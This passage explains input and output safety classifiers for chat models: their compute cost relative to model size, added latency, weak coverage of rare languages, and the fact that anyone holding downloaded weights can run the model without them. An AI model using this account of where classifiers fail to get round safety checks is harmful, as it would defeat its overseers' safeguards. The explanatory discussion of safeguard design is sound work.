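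The amount of extra computing depends on the size of the classifiers relative to the chat model. Suppose each classifier has 1 billion weights, the input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the request and the reply. Together they add at most about 3% to the computing for a chat model with 70 billion weights, but could add up to 25% for one with 8 billion. The output classifier may also delay the reply, unless it checks the text as the chat model produces it.

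Distribution shift also affects these classifiers, for instance when users write in a language that was rare in the training data, but retraining a small classifier is cheaper than retraining the chat model. Anyone who can download the chat model's weights can run it without the classifiers, so classifiers mainly suit models that a company runs on its own computers.
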